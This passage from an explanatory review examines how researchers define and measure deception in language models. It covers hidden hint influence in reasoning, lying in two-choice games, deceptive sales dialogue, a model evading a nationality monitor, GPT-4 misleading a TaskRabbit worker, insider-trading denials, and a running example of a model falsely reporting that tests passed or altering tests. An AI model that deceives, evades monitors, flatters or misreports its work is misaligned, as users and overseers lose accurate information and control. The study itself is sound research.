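Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that hints had influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Across types of hint, it ranged from 35.5% for hints about the model's own earlier answer to 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers.

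These percentages depend heavily on the wording of the hints and on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study, and Young suggests that more explicit hints partly explain the difference. For the professor's hint, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge, found acknowledgments in 53.9% of cases. A second method, which searched for keywords and referred unclear cases to three other models, found them in 97.3%. In all these studies, models often failed to mention an influence, but the measured rates varied.

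In a cruder keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and "systematically suppress" it in their answers. The gap also fits the idea that training shapes answers for readers more than it shapes reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select one option, and short answers would produce the same gap because they leave out most of the reasoning.

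The hint test also cannot establish whether a model's reasoning is a cue or a signal. Reasoning that omits a hint could still be a cue, since cues can be incomplete, just as a mouse's rustle reveals its location but not its colour. Reasoning that mentions every hint need not be a cue, because graders could have rewarded the model for mentioning them. Whether a model that leaves out a hint deceives anyone is a separate question.

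### Reading the network directly

Researchers can also read a model's activations, the numbers its network computes between input and output. They usually train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers. Lowe and colleagues trained probes on their game-playing agents' activations, and also found that the last internal layer separated situations by the act the agent was about to choose. Young cites work that checked whether activations contained information about an answer's correctness that the written reasoning did not.

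Activations fit the definition of a cue better than written reasoning does, though none of these researchers calls them one. Training shapes activations for their effect on later parts of the same network, and researchers train the probe to read them. Only the probe, which is the receiver, is adapted to the researcher's purpose, so the information it picks up is leakage. The probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

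A model's activations can become signals if training starts to change the model that produces them. Zhang and Emu describe a system called Interlat, which trains an adapter so that one model can use another's internal states. The sender's states are still cues if only the adapter changes, but if training also changed the sender according to how well the receiver did, those states would begin to exist partly for their effect on the receiver.

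## Criteria for deception in language models

Suppose a language model repairs a program and tells its user that it ran the tests and they all passed, when it ran none. The user believes the report and releases the program. Researchers disagree about whether a false report that the user acts on is enough for deception. Some use functional criteria, under which the answer depends on whether misleading the user benefits the model. Others consider what the model believed and intended, and some recent work examines the mechanism that produced the false report.

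### Conditions borrowed from animals

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) applies Searcy and Nowicki's conditions for functional deception to a language model and a human receiver. The false test report meets these conditions if the user responds by releasing the program, which would be appropriate if the tests had passed, and the release benefits the model. Kenton and colleagues preferred a functional definition because nobody knows how to establish what a model intends.

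The definition of deception for language models changes Searcy and Nowicki's in one way, by counting the withholding of a signal as something a receiver can register. Searcy and Nowicki excluded withholding because the idea mostly suits cooperative situations, and animals that fight or choose mates often aren't cooperating. People want AI systems to cooperate with them, so under the new definition a model can deceive by withholding information. The definition also counts white lies as deception.

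It is less obvious what benefits a model. Kenton and colleagues suggest higher reward or lower loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They see this as an advantage over biology, where fitness is hard to measure, because developers choose the training objective and can measure it. The benefit could also be progress towards a goal that researchers infer from the model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

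This works for a model that learned from people's reactions. If raters gave higher marks to reports that said tests had passed, and never checked, their mistaken beliefs led to reward for the model. After release, a user's mistaken belief may bring the model no reward, but the benefit in training can still explain the behaviour, just as past meals explain the *Photuris* firefly's flash.

The definition fits less well if a model has only learned to predict text. Its training loss depends only on how well it predicts the next word of existing documents, so the model may lower its loss by repeating a popular misconception, but not by getting anyone to believe it. On a strict reading of the definition, such a model can't deceive anyone, even if its output misleads people.

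Kenton and colleagues kept the condition about benefit for a practical reason. Models make errors for many reasons, including chance, but developers may be able to prevent deception by changing what benefits the model.

### Counting deception by its effects

Park and colleagues proposed a broader, widely used definition in 2024. According to Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, they define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They don't require the system to have beliefs or goals, because they want to group behaviours that pose similar risks. Their examples include bluffing in games, flattery, and people using AI to produce fraudulent text. In the last example, the person has the aim and the model is only a tool.

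Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, also set intention aside. They count a signal as deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The receiver's action benefits the sender, or could do so.
2. The action is reasonable given what the receiver believes.
3. The receiver's belief differs from the sender's, whether or not it is false.

The third condition doesn't mention intention, but it requires the model to have a belief. Oddly, it would also count some true statements as deception. If a man told his guest that there were no more trains, unaware that the railway had cancelled the last one, he would deceive the guest by telling him the truth. Elsewhere the survey describes deception as causing false beliefs, which avoids this result.

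A language model that lacks access to references may invent a plausible citation. The survey *AI Deception* treats this hallucination as an error, even if it happens to please the user, but as deception if the model consistently exploits invented citations to gain trust. It proposes three checks: whether the false output becomes more likely as its benefit increases, whether it recurs in similar contexts, and whether it changes what receivers believe and do.

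The first check needs a careful experiment. Suppose a model invents citations mostly on obscure questions, where users are also least able to check them. Invented citations would then be most common where users are most likely to believe them, even if ignorance were their only cause. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with raters who check citations and one with raters who don't. If only the second copy kept inventing citations, the benefit of being believed would explain the difference.

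These checks don't separate flattery from deception, and aren't meant to, because the survey lists sycophancy as a form of deception. Suppose a user says that their essay is excellent, and a model agrees because training rewarded agreement. If the essay is poor, the agreement misleads the user about it. If the essay is excellent, whether the agreement misleads the user depends on what they take it to mean. They may take it to mean only that the essay is excellent, which is true, or that the model assessed the essay and found it excellent, which may be false. As with the frogs' deep calls, we have to establish what the signal means to its receiver before we can classify the case under a functional definition.

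### Lying about a choice of A or B

Some of the best-known evidence of deception by models is anecdotal. For example, GPT-4 once pretended to be a person with impaired vision to get a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) cites a critique of such research, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025). According to the critique, much of the work on strategic deception relies on anecdotes, measures very specific situations, or lacks hypotheses and control conditions.

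Taylor and Bergen's own study partly answers this. They registered their hypotheses in advance and tested 18 models in games where the model and another player each choose A or B. The model chooses privately, then writes a message to the other player, who chooses next. In the main game, Matching Pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. A model that wants a match and has chosen A would benefit from announcing B, because an opponent who believed it would choose A.

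Taylor and Bergen ran each of five conditions 144 times per model, for 12,960 trials in all. They counted a trial as misrepresentation if the message clearly named the action the model hadn't chosen. The prompt contained no instruction to lie, and four of the conditions gave the models less reason to lie than the fifth, or discouraged it.

| Changed condition | Why lying should be rarer | Models that misrepresented significantly less than in the main game |
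| --- | --- | --- |
| Both players always earn 0 | Lying gains nothing | 11 of 18 |
| The other player has already chosen | The message comes too late | 11 of 18 |
| Both players do best by cooperating | Their interests are closer | 4 of 18 |
| The prompt adds "Remember that lying is morally wrong" | It discourages lying | 8 of 18 |

When Taylor and Bergen corrected for the number of comparisons, the effect of changing the payoffs remained in only four models. Models that scored higher on a test of causal reasoning tended to respond more to the removal of all payoffs (a correlation of 0.57).

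This study measures functional deception. Misrepresentation counts as deception only if the model would benefit when a trusting opponent acts on it, so the differences between conditions matter more than the rate in any one condition. The highest rate in the main game was about 50%, which a model could also reach by naming an action at random. An opponent who knew that half the messages were false would learn nothing from them, as in the equilibrium where interests are completely opposed. But naming actions at random should produce the same rate of misrepresentation in every condition, and for many of these models the rate differed between conditions.

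In the cooperative game, models announced the cooperative choice and then took the safer one in 244 trials, and did the reverse in only 66. The models may have been protecting themselves in case their partner did not cooperate. If so, lying still had some benefit in this condition, which would help explain why only four models lied less.

The study addresses the complaint about missing controls, but two-choice games are a very specific situation, and Taylor and Bergen accept that nobody knows how far the behaviour extends beyond them. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

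### How far the listener ends up from the truth

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect on the listener more directly. In one of its four tasks, a model playing a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The seller's prompt lists the house's true features. After each of the seller's turns, another model estimates what the buyer now believes. The paper's measure, belief misalignment, is the gap between those beliefs and the truth.

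Suppose the house has no garage and the buyer initially believes with probability 0.5 that it has one. An honest seller might lower this to 0.05, and a dishonest one might raise it to 0.95. An earlier measure, which recorded only how much the belief changed, would give both sellers a score of 0.45. Belief misalignment gives the honest seller 0.05 and the dishonest one 0.95.

Abdulhai and colleagues found that this measure agreed with human judgements of deception better than the others they tested. Across eight models, they found deception in about 26% of turns when the prompt gave the model an ordinary goal. Models trained on human feedback averaged 43%. When they trained a model with a reward for avoiding deception, it deceived 77.6% less than other models trained to follow instructions.

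In the terms used for animals, belief misalignment measures misinformation. It doesn't require a benefit to the speaker, so a seller that misread its prompt would score as badly as one that lied. The measure also depends on a trusting listener, since Abdulhai and colleagues model a buyer who takes each statement to be very probably true. If every seller called every house spacious, real buyers would learn to discount the word, just as female swallows can still rank males whose tail streamers are all too long.

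### Intention without a mind to inspect

Ward, Everitt and colleagues proposed an intentional definition in 2023 that refers only to behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement was false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were certain anyway, the agent would be content with the other policy. One agent then deceives another about a statement if:

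1. it intentionally causes the other's decision;
2. the other believes the statement, which is false;
3. the deceiver doesn't believe the statement.

Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows which it is, and either defends or retreats. A target sees this choice, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and otherwise earns 0. The signaller earns 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 if the signaller defends when strong or retreats when weak.

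| Signaller | Defends, no attack | Retreats, attack | Retreats, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets a payoff of 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. The target can't tell weak defenders from strong ones, but it is right 90% of the time if it attacks none of them.

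When the signaller is weak, this arrangement meets all three conditions. The signaller intends to prevent an attack, because it would retreat, and get 3 instead of 2, if the target were certain not to attack. The target falsely believes that the signaller is strong, because it acts as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and would attack if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it had seen that it was strong or weak. For the same reason, it doesn't believe that it is weak, so this definition doesn't require a deceiver to believe the truth.

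By contrast, the defence is not misleading under the informational definitions of Skyrms and of Fallis and Lewis. Weak and strong signallers both defend, so defending carries no information, and the probability the target assigns to the signaller being weak stays at 0.1. The defence resembles the silence of a mouse among mice that are all silent, which is concealment. The intentional definition counts it as deception because it compares the signaller's policy with an honest one, in which weak signallers retreat.

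The definition of belief is also easy to satisfy. The target would leave defenders alone even if only 51% of them were strong, and it would still count as believing that each one was strong. Likewise, a *Photinus* male that approaches a flash despite a 20% risk of a predator counts as believing that a mate is there.

A more serious problem is that the definition doesn't require any connection between the false belief and what the deceiver did. Suppose a shopkeeper cuts the price of milk so that a customer will buy some. The customer buys it only because he wrongly thinks he has none at home. The shopkeeper doesn't know whether he has any. She has intentionally caused his decision, and he has a false belief that she doesn't share, so her price cut counts as deception under this definition. The traditional definition avoids this by requiring an intention to cause the false belief, and this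 one could add a similar condition.

An advantage of the definition is that a computer can apply it. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks every possible situation in a game for deception. Agents trained without safeguards learned to deceive in both the war game and a second game, in which the signaller advises the target on a bet. When the program rejected deceptive policies during training, the agents learned the best honest policy in both games. An alternative method trained the signaller as if its actions couldn't affect the target. This worked in the war game, but in the betting game it left the signaller with nothing to learn, because the signaller could earn something only by influencing the bet.

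Nobody can list every situation that a language model might face and the payoffs in each, but researchers can still use the question behind the definition of intention to test a model. They could tell the model that repaired the program that its user will accept the work whatever it says about tests. If the model then admits that it ran none, it probably made the false report to gain acceptance. If it still claims that the tests passed, gaining acceptance is not the reason for the false report.

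### Why a model's beliefs are hard to establish

Even this experiment assumes that the model believes what the researchers tell it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that such assumptions often fail. They want to detect strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing a detector requires some examples that are clearly deceptive and others that are clearly honest, and Smith and colleagues think researchers lack such examples.

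Their view of belief is similar to Ward's. A system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one helps predict what it does. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain.

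Smith and colleagues describe a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which then decided whether to grant the loan. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex, like a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. Smith and colleagues think the reflex more likely, but the summaries alone are not enough to tell.

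Role-play also makes it difficult to decide what counts as deception. MASK, a set of prompts for measuring how often models lie, includes a scenario in which a secret service agent has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was secure, but it also wrote that it had snapped to attention with a ramrod-straight posture. The reply would count as dishonest under MASK, but it reads more like fiction, and novelists don't deceive their readers by writing a liar's dialogue.

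A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

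In conversation, a model's only actions are its statements, so if it says one thing in one context and the opposite in another, an observer can't tell which it believes. The false test report is easier to judge, because running tests is an action that leaves a record. The record shows that the report is false, and if the model's input included that record, the model had the information it needed to report correctly.

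That still doesn't make the report strategic. Smith and colleagues say that when models alter tests so that their code passes, the behaviour is probably closer to a reflex that training has rewarded. They leave flattery out of their detection problem because developers can measure it and train against it in ordinary ways, whereas a strategic deceiver might work to defeat the measurement.

### Contradictions on harmless questions

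Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tried to measure belief and intention in models that had no obvious reason to deceive. They gave 16 models lists of who can contact whom, and asked whether the first person could reach the last through the others. The chain was complete in half of the basic problems and missing one link in the rest, where the right answer was no. The lists contained 3 to 80 people, with 1,000 questions of each kind at each length.

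Their intention score compares a model's accuracy on the two kinds of list:

ρ = log( share of complete chains answered correctly / share of broken chains answered correctly )

A score of 0 means the model does equally well on both. A positive score means it tends to fill in missing links, which they call fabrication, and a negative score means it tends to overlook real links, which they call concealment. They also asked each question in reversed form and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the word "yes".

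Wu and colleagues' behaviour score, δ, is the probability that a model gets a long question about a broken chain wrong and a shorter follow-up question right. The follow-up covers a smaller part of the chain that still includes the gap. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the shorter question as the model's belief, because psychologists have found that people are more likely to answer truthfully when a question is easy.

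Both scores rose with the length of the list for most models, but fell again for some weaker models on the longest lists. The two scores were also correlated across models (above 0.69). Of the four models that Wu and colleagues examined most closely, o3-mini tended towards concealment and the other three towards fabrication.

They concede that neither score alone shows deception. A high ρ could come from a consistent mistake, and a high δ from a model that guesses when a problem is too hard. They argue that high scores on both are strong evidence of deception.

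But a model can get high scores on both without deceiving anyone. Suppose it answers every short question correctly but can't follow long chains, and 90% of the time it assumes they are complete. It will correctly classify 90% of complete chains and 10% of broken ones, so ρ is log(9), or about 2.2 with natural logarithms. It will also contradict itself on 90% of broken chains, so δ is 0.9. If the assumption becomes more common as lists get longer, both scores will rise.

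Another of their results fits this explanation. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt in which the user says they strongly suspect a path exists, ρ moved towards fabrication in the two models tested, but δ hardly changed. This suggests δ depends mostly on the difficulty of the questions. Shkolnikov also objects that misleading the user doesn't benefit the model in this task, so even a genuine preference for one answer wouldn't show a deceptive aim.

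### Whether deception explains the output

Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, illustrates the problem with a device that tosses two coins. One coin determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other whether it admits to doing so. A quarter of the time the device trades and denies it, but the user's beliefs don't affect either coin. In his view, researchers who claim deception have to show that the output was selected partly because it could mislead someone.

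He tested several steps of this argument on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one experiment, he tested whether a later answer reveals an earlier belief. He told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point every run contained exactly the same text, so no run could hold a choice that the others lacked. When he then asked what the model had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten options. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models later gave that answer a probability of about 99.9%. The models can therefore keep a secret that is in their text, but a later answer doesn't prove that they had a secret earlier. The follow-up questions of Wu and colleagues have the same weakness.

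Chance can also produce a false report. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and a separate procedure usually picks among the high-scoring words at random. Shkolnikov showed Gemma and Qwen an equipment log and asked a question with a clear answer. The procedure could have picked the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, it did so about a fifth of the time, sometimes when the model had scored the true answer higher. A single false test report might be an accident of this kind, so researchers should check the scores as well as the words.

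His most important experiment varied what the receiver knew. The model played a trading system that had traded on a secret tip and had to tell its manager, Amy, whether it had received inside information. In one version Amy already knew about the tip, and in the other she didn't. A denial could mislead her only if she didn't know about it. On average, Gemma's preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

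The differences behind these averages depended heavily on wording. They were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones. A follow-up experiment on how the prompt described Amy's beliefs was inconclusive. The result is still better evidence of deception than a false answer alone, because the truth and the question stayed the same and only the listener's knowledge changed. It resembles the raven experiment, in which an open peephole changed how quickly the birds hid their food, and has a similar limitation. A model could have learned from human writing that people deny things to those who don't know, without representing Amy's beliefs in any richer way.

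Shkolnikov also asked where the strategy came from. Giving the models the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 48 points and Qwen's by 24, compared with giving them only a motive. He concludes that none of these experiments shows a deceptive aim that originated in the model. The origin of the aim matters for whether the model is an independent agent, but not for whether it deceives. A firefly can deceive with a flash it didn't invent, and people learn from others how to lie. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system.

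### Four false test reports

The case of the untested program can take four forms. In the first, the model finds an old test log and mistakes it for the result of its own work. In the second, training rewarded the model for appearing to have finished its work, and it now says that tests passed whether or not anyone could check. In the third, it describes the repair accurately but doesn't mention that it ran no tests. In the fourth, it claims to have run tests only when the user can't see a record of its commands.

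| Criterion | Misreads an old log | Always sounds finished | Leaves out the fact | Lies only when the user can't check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit from the response (Kenton and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes, if the user takes silence for success and this earned reward | Yes, if being believed earned reward |
| Benefit and a difference in belief (*AI Deception*) | No | Yes, if the model believes that it ran none | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
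| Intention shown by changes in policy (Ward and colleagues) | No | Only if it would be honest when acceptance was certain | Only if it would mention the fact when acceptance was certain | Probably |
| Listener's distance from the truth (Abdulhai and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the user assumes that it ran them | Yes |
| Deception explains the output (Shkolnikov) | No | Not on this evidence | Not on this evidence | Probably |

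A mistaken report may please the user as much as any other, but that doesn't explain why the model made it. The report is therefore an error, like a vervet monkey's alarm call at a stork.

The criteria disagree most about the model that always says it has finished its work. Raters rewarded its false reports because they believed them, so it deceives in the functional sense, as a hognose snake does when it plays dead. But it would say the same thing to a user who was watching it work, which is some evidence that it does not plan to mislead anyone. Whether or not the model has beliefs, the developer can address the problem by having raters check the record of its work, so that they stop rewarding false reports.

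Whether the omission misleads the user depends on what the model usually says, as with the monkeys that keep quiet about food. If it nearly always mentions the tests it has run, an attentive user will notice the omission and suspect that it skipped them. If it seldom mentions tests, the user will probably assume that it ran them and release the program. A developer could prevent this mistake by training the model to state in every report whether it ran the tests, provided that someone checks those statements against the record.
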